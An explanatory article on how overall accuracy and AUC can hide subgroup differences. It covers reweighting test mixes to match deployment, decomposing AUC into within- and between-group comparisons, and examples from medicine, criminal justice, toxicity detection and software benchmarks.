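# How overall scores such as AUC hide differences between subgroups, and how to estimate performance at deployment

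## Overall scores and the mix of cases behind them

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into two kinds, such as malignant and benign tumours, or fraudulent and honest payments. Developers usually sum up its performance in one overall score, such as the accuracy (the share of cases the model gets right) or the AUC (a measure of how well it ranks cases). They compute this score on a test set, which contains cases whose right answers they already know. Similarly, developers of language models report the share of benchmark questions that a model answers correctly.

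An overall score depends on the test set as well as the model. If the test set holds mostly easy cases, the score will be high, and a hospital or company with harder cases may see worse results from the same model. A subgroup, or slice, is a part of the population whose cases share some property, such as the hospital they come from, their language or the type of disease. The mix is the proportion of cases in each subgroup. The test mix is the mix in the test set, and the deployment mix is the mix in the population where people use the model.

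### From scores to decisions

Most classifiers output a score for each case, often an estimated probability. The user chooses a threshold, and the model flags every case whose score reaches it. Positives are the cases that have the property the classifier is meant to detect, negatives are those that lack it, and the base rate is the share of positives in the population.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the ADNEX model as a real example. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help doctors choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Of the 894 women in the data, 434 had a malignant tumour, a base rate of 49%. The results at a 10% threshold were as follows.

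| | Malignant (positive) | Benign (negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Four common measures come straight from these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of positives that the model flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of negatives that it leaves unflagged: 296 of 460, or 64%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are in fact positive: 414 of 578, or 72%.
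- Accuracy counts both kinds of correct decision: 710 of 894, or 79%.

The threshold is low on purpose. It corresponds to accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour that receives one.

A higher threshold would generally raise specificity and lower sensitivity. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against one minus specificity for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC is also the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting half. The ADNEX data contain 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour. The model's AUC of 0.91 means that the malignant tumour had the higher score in about 91% of them. A model that cannot tell the two apart would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

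The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but the probabilities would then be too low to support advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

The base rate, by contrast, strongly affects some of these measures. Suppose only 10% of a clinic's patients have malignant tumours, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 1,000 women, the model would flag about 95 of the 100 malignant tumours and 321 of the 900 benign ones. Positive predictive value would fall from 72% to 23%. Accuracy would fall from 79% to 67%, because at this threshold the model does worse on benign tumours, which now make up most of the cases.

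### Accuracy as a weighted average

The fall in accuracy at the imagined clinic is one instance of a general rule, with positives and negatives as the two subgroups. The rule holds for any division of the cases into subgroups that do not overlap. The number of correct decisions in a subgroup is its size times its accuracy. Adding these numbers up and dividing by the total number of cases gives

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K

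where K is the number of subgroups, w_k is the share of cases in subgroup k, and a_k is the model's accuracy there. The shares add up to one, so overall accuracy is an average of the subgroup accuracies, weighted by the mix.

Suppose a model gets 95% of easy cases right and 70% of hard ones. On a test set of 900 easy and 100 hard cases, it gets 855 easy and 70 hard cases right, so its accuracy is 92.5%. At deployment, half of the cases are hard. Out of 1,000 cases, the model gets 475 easy and 350 hard ones right, so its accuracy is 82.5%. The ten-point drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of cases, since the model's accuracy on each kind is the same.

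An average that weights all groups equally also assumes a particular mix of cases, one in which every group is the same size. *Change is Hard* (2023), a study of models under changing subgroup proportions, defines "adjusted accuracy" as the average accuracy on a dataset with this mix. For the model above, this would be 82.5%, which is correct only for a population split evenly between easy and hard cases. Some language model benchmarks similarly give tasks equal weight. BIG-bench, for example, averages over 204 tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with the average that users experience, which is weighted by how often they bring each kind of task to the model, and proposes replacing the equal weights with deployment weights.

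SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from public code repositories, provides real figures for this calculation. The annotators who checked the problems estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that about 90% of the problems had estimates under one hour. They attribute this to how the problems were selected. The benchmark's creators kept only merged fixes that also changed the project's tests, which favours small, isolated bugs, and the annotators then removed problems with unclear descriptions.

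Vals AI's September 2026 results page for *SWE-bench Verified* gives success rates by time band for 88 entries. The table below shows the rates for two entries alongside the benchmark's mix of tasks and the mix for an invented engineering team with more long tasks.

| Time needed by an engineer | Share of benchmark | Share of team's work | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 38.8% | 20% | 92% | 98% |
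| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52.2% | 40% | 81% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8.4% | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 0.6% | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| **Overall, benchmark mix** | | | 82.6% | 97.0% |
| **Overall, team's mix** | | | 70.8% | 94.4% |

For GPT 5.5, the benchmark score is almost 12 points too high for this team. For Claude Opus 5, it is less than 3 points too high, because the model does nearly as well on long tasks as on short ones. The figures for long tasks are rough, since only 42 problems fall in the one-to-four-hour band and three in the band above it.

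### When a gap appears and how large it can be

A change in the mix of cases can alter overall accuracy only if the model is more accurate in some subgroups than in others. A model with 90% accuracy in every subgroup has 90% accuracy under any mix. A model with very uneven accuracy keeps the same overall score until the mix changes, and even then the score may stay the same, because changes in the proportions of several subgroups can cancel out.

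There is also a simple limit on the size of the change. First, find the share of cases that moves between subgroups, by adding up the increases of all subgroups that grow. (The decreases of the others add up to the same amount. Statisticians know this quantity as the total variation distance between the two mixes.) Then take the range of subgroup accuracies, which is the highest minus the lowest. The change in overall accuracy is at most the range times the share that moves:

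|change in overall accuracy| ≤ (highest a_k − lowest a_k) × share of cases that moves

When a share of cases moves from one subgroup to another, overall accuracy changes by that share times the difference between the two subgroups' accuracies. That difference can't exceed the range from the lowest subgroup accuracy to the highest, so overall accuracy can rise or fall by at most the share moved times that range.

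In the example with easy and hard cases, the range is 25 points and the hard cases grow from 10% to 50%, so 0.4 of the population moves. The limit is 25 × 0.4 = 10 points, which equals the drop from 92.5% to 82.5%. The change always equals the limit when there are two subgroups, but it is usually smaller when there are more, because not all of the movement is from the best subgroup to the worst. For the invented engineering team, about 0.32 of the tasks move. GPT 5.5 has a range of 42 points, so its limit is 42 × 0.32, or about 13 points, and its actual change is 11.8 points.

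The limit is useful even to someone who knows little about the deployment mix, because the share of cases that moves between subgroups can't exceed one. If subgroup accuracies are within three percentage points of each other, changing the subgroups' proportions can't shift overall accuracy by more than three points.

A change in the mix of cases can also raise performance. Suppose the developers had filled half of their test set with hard cases, perhaps to study the model's failures. They would have reported 82.5%. A user with 90% easy cases would then see 92.5%, so the overall score would have understated performance by ten points. The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to its harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that software for monitoring incoming data tends to raise alarms over harmless shifts if it only measures how far the inputs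 have moved.

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) divided 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into subdomains and measured how evenly 36 language models performed across them. It then removed questions that were very similar to others, which trimmed the overrepresented subdomains. As expected from a weighted average, accuracy shifted substantially on benchmarks where performance was uneven, such as PubMedQA (medical research questions), and stayed comparatively stable where it was even, as on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). But the contrast is probably larger than unevenness alone would produce, because the procedure removed more questions from the uneven benchmarks and so changed their mix more.

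In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) place each question on a continuous difficulty scale from 0 to 1 instead of in bands. They measure the mismatch between the benchmark's mix and the intended mix by how much of the benchmark would have to move along the scale, and how far, to match the intended mix (the Wasserstein distance). They prove a limit like the one above. If the performance gap between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap under the intended mix by at most L times that distance.

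In 10 of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues examined, the difficulty of the items would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the scale to be evenly spread. They stress that an even spread is only a neutral default for when nobody has stated a target. They found that many benchmarks give much more weight to some levels of difficulty than to others, and a given user may or may not want that weighting.

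### Mixture shift and within-group shift

The calculations so far assume that the model's accuracy within each subgroup is the same at deployment as in the test. This holds under mixture shift, where the subgroup proportions change but the joint distribution of scores and labels within each subgroup stays the same. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, call this "subpopulation shift" and write the two populations as mixtures of the same subgroup distributions P₁, …, P_K with different weights. *Source Component Shift Adaptation via Offline Decomposition and Online Mixing Approach* (2025) uses "source component shift" for mixing weights that change over time.

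Within-group shift is a change in how scores and labels are distributed inside a subgroup. Reweighting the subgroups cannot correct for it. Suppose the hard cases at deployment are also harder than those in the test set, and the model gets only 60% of them right instead of 70%. Overall accuracy under the even mix is then 77.5%. The change in mix accounts for ten points of the fall from 92.5%. The other five come from the drop within the hard subgroup, which is not subject to the limit on mixture effects.

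Medical researchers have long called this problem the "spectrum effect". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe an imaginary family doctor who reads two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. One report compared infected patients from a hospital clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. The other tested the general population, and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with symptoms have a bacterial infection. At that base rate, the first report's figures give a positive predictive value of 78% and the second's give 50%. Both calculations use the same base rate, so the difference must come from the kinds of infected and uninfected people in each study.

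Such differences seem to be fairly common. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review that found sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with the base rate in about a third of 23 meta-analyses. The earlier calculation for a clinic with 10% malignant tumours held both measures fixed, so it may be too simple for a real clinic.

Whether a change counts as mixture shift or within-group shift depends partly on the choice of subgroups. If the only subgroups are "infected" and "not infected", the doctor faces a within-group shift. If infected patients are further divided into severe and mild cases, some of the difference may be a change in proportions, which new weights can account for. The same issue arises with SWE-bench Verified, where nearly half of the problems come from a single project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain think language models were probably trained on the benchmark's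 repositories, so a fifteen-minute fix in a company's private code may be harder for a model than a fifteen-minute fix in Django. Reweighting by time band would miss this difference, but a test set that also separated familiar from unfamiliar code could capture at least part of it.

The weighted average works for accuracy because each prediction is right or wrong by itself and belongs to one subgroup. The AUC is computed from pairs of one positive and one negative case, which may come from different subgroups. No subgroup's own AUC includes these mixed pairs, so the overall AUC can differ from any average of the subgroup AUCs.

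## How the overall AUC combines comparisons within and between subgroups

A pair whose positive and negative come from the same subgroup counts toward that subgroup's within-group AUC. A mixed pair counts toward a between-group AUC, which is the probability that a random positive from one subgroup scores above a random negative from another. The overall AUC is the average of these AUCs, each weighted by its share of the pairs. The between-group AUCs often have most of the weight. For example, with ten subgroups of equal size and base rate, 90% of the pairs are mixed.

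### Sorting the pairs

Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, work through an example with six cases. In group 1, two positives score 0.9 and 0.8, and one negative scores 0.4. In group 2, one positive scores 0.6, and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each positive with each negative gives nine pairs, of four types depending on which group each case comes from.

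| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Correctly ordered | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Group 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Group 1 | Group 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Group 2 | Group 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Group 2 | Group 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The model orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, so the overall AUC is 0.89. Within group 2 it does no better than chance, but only two of the nine pairs are within that group.

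The same count works for any number of subgroups. Suppose a test set has P positives, of which P_g come from subgroup g, and N negatives, of which N_h come from subgroup h. Then P_g × N_h pairs have their positive in g and their negative in h. Let a(g,h) be the share of these pairs in which the positive has the higher score, with ties counting half. The number of correctly ordered pairs of this type is P_g × N_h × a(g,h). Adding up these numbers for every combination of g and h, and dividing by the total number of pairs, P × N, gives

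overall AUC = Σ_g Σ_h (P_g / P) × (N_h / N) × a(g,h)

Each a(g,h) is thus weighted by the share of positives that come from g times the share of negatives that come from h. The terms with g = h contain the within-group AUCs, and the rest contain the between-group AUCs. With two subgroups, A and B, there are four terms. The values a(A,B) and a(B,A) can be very different, because the first compares A's positives with B's negatives and the second compares B's positives with A's negatives.

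Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proved this formula and named the between-group AUC "xAUC", short for cross-AUC. Sudjianto and Liu use the same formula, although they present their version as the first formal decomposition. Their main contribution is applying it to clusters, which are subgroups that software finds by grouping similar cases.

The weights add up to one, so the overall AUC lies between the lowest and highest a(g,h). It can lie outside the range of the within-group AUCs because the average also includes comparisons between groups.

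### How the weights depend on the mix

The shares of positives and negatives that a subgroup supplies depend on its size and its base rate. Let w_g be the share of the population in subgroup g, as before, and let π_g be the base rate there. Positives from g then make up w_g π_g of the population, and negatives from g make up w_g (1 − π_g). Adding up the positives from all subgroups gives the overall base rate:

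p = w₁π₁ + w₂π₂ + … + w_K π_K

Subgroup g therefore supplies w_g π_g / p of all positives, and subgroup h supplies w_h (1 − π_h) / (1 − p) of all negatives. Putting these shares into the formula gives

overall AUC = [Σ_g Σ_h w_g w_h π_g (1 − π_h) a(g,h)] / [p (1 − p)]

Under mixture shift, the base rates and the values a(g,h) stay fixed, and only the shares w change. Each term in the numerator multiplies two shares, one for the subgroup of each case in the pair. The denominator is also quadratic in the shares, because p is a weighted sum of them. The overall AUC is therefore a ratio of two quadratic functions of the shares. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) expresses the difference between two models' AUCs in the same form.

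Accuracy depends on one case at a time, so it changes linearly as the subgroup mix shifts from one population's to another's. The AUC follows a curve and can rise and then fall during the same shift.

The AUC is independent of the base rate if the score distributions of positives and negatives each stay the same. A change in the subgroup mix usually alters those distributions, because it changes which subgroups the positives and negatives come from. Even then, the mix has no effect on the AUC if every a(g,h) is the same.

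### When membership predicts the label

Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have base rates of 80% and 20%. A model gives every case in A a score of 0.8 and every case in B a score of 0.2. All scores within each group are tied, so the AUC within each group is 0.50. Group A contains 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, and group B contains the rest.

| Positive from | Negative from | Weight | a(g,h) | Contribution |
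|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| A | B | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| B | A | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| B | B | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| **Overall AUC** | | | | **0.80** |

A doctor who sees only patients from group A would learn nothing from this model about which of them have the disease, even though its overall AUC of 0.80 would usually suggest that it is useful.

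The example also shows how sensitive the AUC can be to the mix of groups. If group A grows from 50% to 90% of the population, the overall AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.64. If only group A remains, it falls to 0.50. A change of mix can't move overall accuracy outside the range of the subgroup accuracies, but it can change the overall AUC even when the within-group AUCs are identical, as they are here (both 0.50).

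The overall AUC can exceed every within-group AUC only if the average of the between-group AUCs, weighted by number of pairs, is higher than the best within-group AUC. This usually happens when subgroup membership predicts the label and the score reflects that. Pairs with a positive from the high-risk group and a negative from the low-risk group are then easy to order and very common. In the example, they make up 64% of all pairs.

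A study of heart disease may contain a real example of this. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested PREVENT, an equation that predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Among patients with public insurance, the within-group AUC was only 0.676, but the "group-level AUC", which covers every pair with at least one member in the group, was 0.825. Public insurance in the United States covers many older people, so these patients probably had more heart disease than others, which would make many of the mixed pairs easy to rank correctly.

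But that result depends on how the researchers defined a pair. In a second analysis, which compared patients by how soon they developed the disease, the group-level figure for public insurance (0.630) was lower than the within-group figure (0.683).

### When score scales differ

Now suppose that both groups have a base rate of 50% and that the model ranks cases perfectly within each group. But it gives every case in group A a higher score than any case in group B. For example, negatives might score 0.8 and positives 0.9 in group A, while negatives score 0.1 and positives 0.2 in group B.

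Each group supplies half of the positives and half of the negatives, so each of the four types of pair has a weight of 0.25. Both within-group AUCs are 1. A's positives always score above B's negatives, so a(A,B) is also 1. B's positives never score above A's negatives, so a(B,A) is 0. The overall AUC is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75.

More groups make the loss larger. Movahhedrad and colleagues use a similar construction with any number of groups, each with the same base rate and its own separate range of scores. Two randomly chosen cases come from the same group with probability w₁² + w₂² + … + w_K². The model always orders a pair correctly when both cases come from one group, and it is right half of the time when they don't. This gives

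overall AUC = ½ + ½ (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_K²)

For two equal groups this is 0.75, and for ten it is 0.55. A model can therefore rank perfectly within each of ten groups and have an overall AUC close to that of random guessing.

The overall AUC can fall below every within-group AUC only if the between-group AUCs are, on average, lower than the worst within-group AUC, and by enough to outweigh any better within-group AUCs. This usually happens because score scales differ between groups in a way that does not match their base rates. For example, a score of 0.3 might mean high risk in one hospital and low risk in another.

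Improving the model within a subgroup can lower the overall AUC. *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* (2022) shows this with three subgroups, each with one negative and one positive example. In two of them, the negative scores 0.1 and the positive 0.5. In the third, the negative scores 0.3 and the positive 0.2, so its within-group AUC is 0. The overall AUC is 8/9, or 0.89, because the model ranks only that pair in the wrong order. Suppose a new version of the model gives the third subgroup's negative 0.6 and its positive 0.7. All three within-group AUCs are now 1, but the third subgroup's negative scores above the positives of the other two, so the overall AUC drops to 7/9, or 0.78.

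In practice, scores overlap more than in these examples. Suppose that the scores of positives and negatives in each group follow bell curves of the same width, with the positives one standard deviation higher on average. By Kallus and Zhou's formula for the AUC of such scores, both within-group AUCs are 0.76. If the two groups use the same scale, both between-group AUCs and the overall AUC are also 0.76, under any mix. If every score in group A then rises by one standard deviation, the within-group AUCs stay the same, but a(A,B) rises to 0.92 and a(B,A) falls to 0.50. With equally large groups, the effect on the overall AUC depends on the base rates.

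| Base rate in A | Base rate in B | Each within-group AUC | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The same upward shift in A's scores raises the overall AUC when A is the high-risk group and lowers it when A is the low-risk group. With equal base rates, the shift lowers the overall AUC by only about two points, because the gain in one between-group AUC offsets most of the loss in the other.

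Uncertainty scores for language models can differ greatly in scale between sets of questions. Movahhedrad and colleagues tested 35 methods for estimating how uncertain a language model is about its answers, using four question sets that included school mathematics and trivia. For the median method, the share of scores below a certain cut-off differed by 79 percentage points between the two most different sets.

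The researchers then converted the scores to ranks within each question set, which reduced this difference to 8 points and left the within-group AUCs unchanged. They note that this can discard useful information. If the model makes more mistakes in mathematics than in trivia, for instance, uncertainty scores should be higher for mathematics, and ranking within each set removes that information.

### Comparison with Simpson's paradox

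In Simpson's paradox, a relationship holds in every subgroup but disappears or reverses in the whole population. This can happen with the AUC. Suppose that, in each of the earlier groups with base rates of 80% and 20%, a model scores every positive above every negative, but it also scores every case in the low-risk group above every case in the high-risk group. With the weights from the first example's table, the overall AUC is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36, so a random positive from the whole population is more likely to score below a random negative than above it.

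The cause is confounding, in which a third factor affects both quantities under study. Here that factor is group membership, which is related to the score and the label in opposite directions. Confounding also explains the first example, where the score predicted the label in the whole population but in neither group.

There is no confounding in the example with perfect rankings and an overall AUC of 0.75, because both groups have the same base rate and membership is therefore unrelated to the label. The overall AUC is still lower than both within-group AUCs. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. A measure is collapsible if its value for the population is a weighted average of its values for the subgroups, which is true of accuracy but not of the AUC.

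*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) gives a medical example of non-collapsibility. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds with and without a treatment. The example drug has an odds ratio of 0.166 for men and 0.167 for women, but 0.26 for both together. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the drug appears to work less well in the whole population than in either sex. Unlike the overall AUC, odds ratios don't involve between-group pairs, and their non-collapsibility comes from the nonlinear relationship between probabilities and odds.

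If two models are tested on the same cases, the one with higher accuracy in every subgroup must also have higher overall accuracy. Simpson's paradox can arise for accuracy only if the models are tested on different mixes of subgroups. But a model with a higher AUC in every subgroup can have a lower overall AUC, even on the same cases. The model that ranks cases perfectly within each group has an overall AUC of 0.75, while a model whose within-group and between-group AUCs are all 0.80 would have an overall AUC of 0.80.

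### Between-group AUCs in real models

The decomposition can show how much of an overall AUC comes from comparisons between subgroups. Sudjianto and Liu trained a model to detect credit card fraud on 200,000 artificial transactions, of which 1.83% were fraudulent. Its AUC on the test set was 0.771. Pairs within clusters contributed 0.120, and pairs between clusters 0.651.

The between-cluster contribution was about five times larger mostly because there were more between-cluster pairs, not because the model was five times better at ranking them. Most of the within-cluster AUCs were between 0.6 and 0.8. If their average was also in that range, within-cluster pairs made up about 15% to 20% of the total, and the average between-cluster AUC was about 0.77 to 0.81. The overall AUC is therefore a poor guide to performance inside any one cluster. Three clusters had AUCs below 0.60. Two others contained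 no fraud, so they had no within-cluster AUC, but their honest transactions were still compared with fraud in other clusters.

Kallus and Zhou developed xAUC to study a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had accused the tool of bias because its error rates differed between Black and White defendants. The tool's maker replied, among other things, that the within-group AUCs were similar. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on data about 6,167 defendants. Positives were people who did not reoffend within two years, negatives were people who committed a violent offence, and a higher score meant a higher predicted chance of not reoffending. The results below are averages over 50 random splits of the data.

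| Positive (did not reoffend) | Negative (reoffended) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0.737 |
| White | White | 0.701 |
| Black | White | 0.604 |
| White | Black | 0.813 |

The model's within-group AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants. But the model correctly ordered only 60% of pairs in which a White defendant reoffended and a Black defendant did not, compared with 81% of pairs in which a Black defendant reoffended and a White defendant did not. This 21-point gap is far larger than the standard error of each figure, which was about two points. A second model, trained specifically to rank well, had a gap of 23 points.

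The overall AUC does not show this gap. Black defendants made up about 62% of the positives and 71% of the negatives, judging by other figures in the paper. Weighting the four AUCs by these shares gives about 0.73, which is close to both within-group values because the high between-group AUC offsets the low one.

The same study tested a model of heart disease risk on data from Framingham, a long-running study of residents of a Massachusetts town. The within-group AUC was 0.768 for both men and women. Men who developed the disease scored above women who did not in 79.5% of pairs, while women who developed it scored above men who did not in 73.7%.

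A developer can change the between-group AUCs without changing the ranking within either group. Kallus and Zhou did this by rescaling the scores of Black defendants until the two between-group AUCs were nearly equal, at about 0.72. The overall AUC fell only slightly, from 0.743 to 0.730. But between-group AUCs can be equal without being high. *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with nine cases and two ways of merging the same group rankings into one list. Both make the between-group AUCs equal, but one gives an overall AUC of 0.56 and the other 0.83.

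Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, applied the same idea to models that detect toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones that might drive people away from a discussion. They compared comments that mention a particular identity with all other comments, which they called the background. This gives three AUCs for each identity:

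- Subgroup AUC is the within-group AUC for comments that mention the identity.
- BPSN (background positive, subgroup negative) AUC compares toxic background comments with harmless comments that mention the identity. A low value points to false alarms about the identity.
- BNSP (background negative, subgroup positive) AUC compares harmless background comments with toxic comments that mention the identity. A low value points to missed toxic comments.

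The researchers tested two versions of a classifier from Perspective API, a public service for scoring comments. Their test set contained 77,000 short sentences built from templates with 50 identity terms, and half of the sentences were toxic. For sentences with the word "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0, but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It separated toxic from harmless sentences containing the word almost perfectly, but it scored harmless sentences with the word higher than toxic sentences without it more often than not. The later version, whose developers had tried to reduce this bias, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

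Such a failure has little effect on the overall AUC when the subgroup is small. If each of the 50 terms appeared in 2% of the sentences, the pairs used to compute one term's BPSN AUC would make up just under 2% of all pairs. If the AUC on those pairs fell from 1.0 to 0.43, the overall AUC would fall by only about 0.01.

### When one ranked list serves everyone

Within-group AUCs are not enough on their own, because many users need to compare people from different groups. Wang and colleagues point out that doctors usually apply the same treatment threshold to all patients, so what counts as high risk depends on the whole population. If a model scores one group too low, members of that group will miss out on treatment, however well the model ranks them among themselves. Group membership can also be a legitimate part of a prediction. A model of heart disease that ignored age would be worse,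 even though much of what age adds is a comparison between old and young people.

The two main examples show how much depends on how the scores are used. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, so there are 1,000 positives in total, and a prevention programme has 1,000 places. The organisers could fill the places from one ranked list of all patients. Or they could give each group 500 places and rank its members separately, as two clinics might. The table shows how many of the 1,000 positives would get a place.

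| | One list for everyone | A separate list for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Score depends only on the group (within-group AUCs 0.50, overall 0.80) | 800 | 500 |
| Perfect ranking in each group, different scales (within-group AUCs 1, overall 0.75) | 500 | 1,000 |

Choosing at random would reach about 500 positives. If everyone is ranked in one list, the model that only separates the groups is useful. The model with perfect rankings within each group is no better than chance at this number of places, because it gives all of them to the higher-scoring group. If each group has its own list, the model with perfect rankings is useful and the one that only separates the groups is no better than chance. Which kind of AUC to report therefore depends on whether users will rank everyone together.

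Even with a single list, comparisons between groups are useful only if the list contains more than one group. The first model's advantage would disappear in a clinic that treats only group A. It would also be of little value to a user who already knows each patient's group and the base rates.

A gap between two between-group AUCs does not prove that the scores are wrong, either. In the first example, 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8 are positive, and so are 20% of those with a score of 0.2, so the scores are correct as probabilities. Yet a(A,B) is 1 and a(B,A) is 0, the largest gap possible. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when base rates differ, treating such a gap as unfair involves a moral assumption. The assumption is that people with the same outcome should face similar risks of being ranked wrongly, whatever their group. Some people will reject it where the difference in base rates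 is real.

The difference in base rates may also be an artefact of the data. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how developers of medical models often count untested patients as negative. If doctors test one group less often than another group with the same risk, more of its sick patients will be labelled negative, and its recorded base rate will be too low. A model that learns to give this group lower scores may then get a higher overall AUC on the recorded labels, although it has learned patterns in testing as well as in disease.

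## Choosing a score that fits how the model will be used

The first decision in an evaluation is which score to use, and it depends on what people will do with the model's output. A clinic may work down a ranked list of patients, a hospital may treat everyone whose predicted risk reaches a threshold, and a doctor may tell a patient the predicted risk. A model can work well for one of these uses in every subgroup but fail at another use in some subgroups.

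A review in The Lancet Digital Health found 63 fairness metrics for clinical models in 42 publications, according to the article *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*. Many of these metrics depend on the choice of threshold, and many lack clear clinical validation. Van Calster and colleagues discuss 32 general performance measures. They recommend always reporting the AUC, a plot of predicted against observed risks, a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for positives and negatives.

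### One list or many

Within-group AUCs are enough when each group has its own ranked list. For example, an online shop that ranks products separately for each customer never has to compare one customer's products with another's.

A plain average of the within-group AUCs gives every list equal weight. Weighting by the number of pairs would give large groups more weight than their share of patients. A clinic with 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives has a million pairs, while one with 100 of each has 10,000. The larger clinic has 91% of the patients but would get 99% of the weight.

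For a single shared list, the full set of within-group and between-group AUCs is informative but long, with 100 values for ten subgroups. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed the group-level AUC, which gives one number per subgroup, based on all pairs with at least one member in that subgroup.

The researchers tested the PREVENT equation on the health records of 166,088 people in the United States, 2,934 of whom developed cardiovascular disease caused by clogged arteries. They computed the concordance index, the share of pairs of people in which the person who developed the disease earlier had the higher predicted risk.

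| Patients | Within-group AUC | Group-level AUC | Within-group concordance | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |

The within-group figures are nearly the same for all these groups, but the group-level figures differ by up to eight points. Wang and colleagues conclude that within-group scores can miss differences in how well a model ranks a group's members against everyone else.

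However, the two group-level measures lead to opposite conclusions about which patients are worse off. Asian and Hispanic patients have the lowest group-level AUCs in the table but the highest group-level concordance. Part of the reason may be that follow-up averaged 7.1 years, so the AUC analysis probably counted some people as negatives who would have developed the disease within the ten years that PREVENT covers.

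Another limitation of the group-level AUC is that, for a small group, it consists almost entirely of comparisons with people outside the group. Asian patients made up 9.4% of the test set, so if their base rate matched the overall rate, about 95% of the pairs in their group-level AUC compared an Asian patient with a patient from another group.

The group-level AUC combines pairs in which the group's member is the positive with pairs in which it is the negative, and errors in these two kinds of pair have opposite effects on the group. In Kallus and Zhou's model of reoffending, the group-level AUC would be about 0.73 for Black defendants and 0.72 for White defendants. With only two groups, both figures include every pair with one member from each group, so the 21-point difference in between-group AUC almost disappears. An evaluator who needs to know which group a model favours still has to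 look at the separate between-group AUCs.

### Errors at a shared threshold

A model can have the same AUC in two groups but different error rates when the same threshold applies to everyone. Suppose scores in group A are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for negatives and 1.81 for positives. In group B, every score is one point lower. This shift doesn't change the ranking within group B, so the AUC within each group is 0.90. If the model flags everyone with a score of at least 0.5, the results are as follows:

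| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 62% |
| Specificity | 69% | 93% |
| Accuracy, if half of the cases are positive | 80% | 78% |

The model misses 38% of the positives in group B but only 10% in group A. Accuracy is still nearly equal in the two groups, because group B's fewer false alarms offset its extra missed cases. The between-group AUCs would show the problem. Group A's positives score above group B's negatives in 98% of pairs, while group B's positives score above group A's negatives in only 72%.

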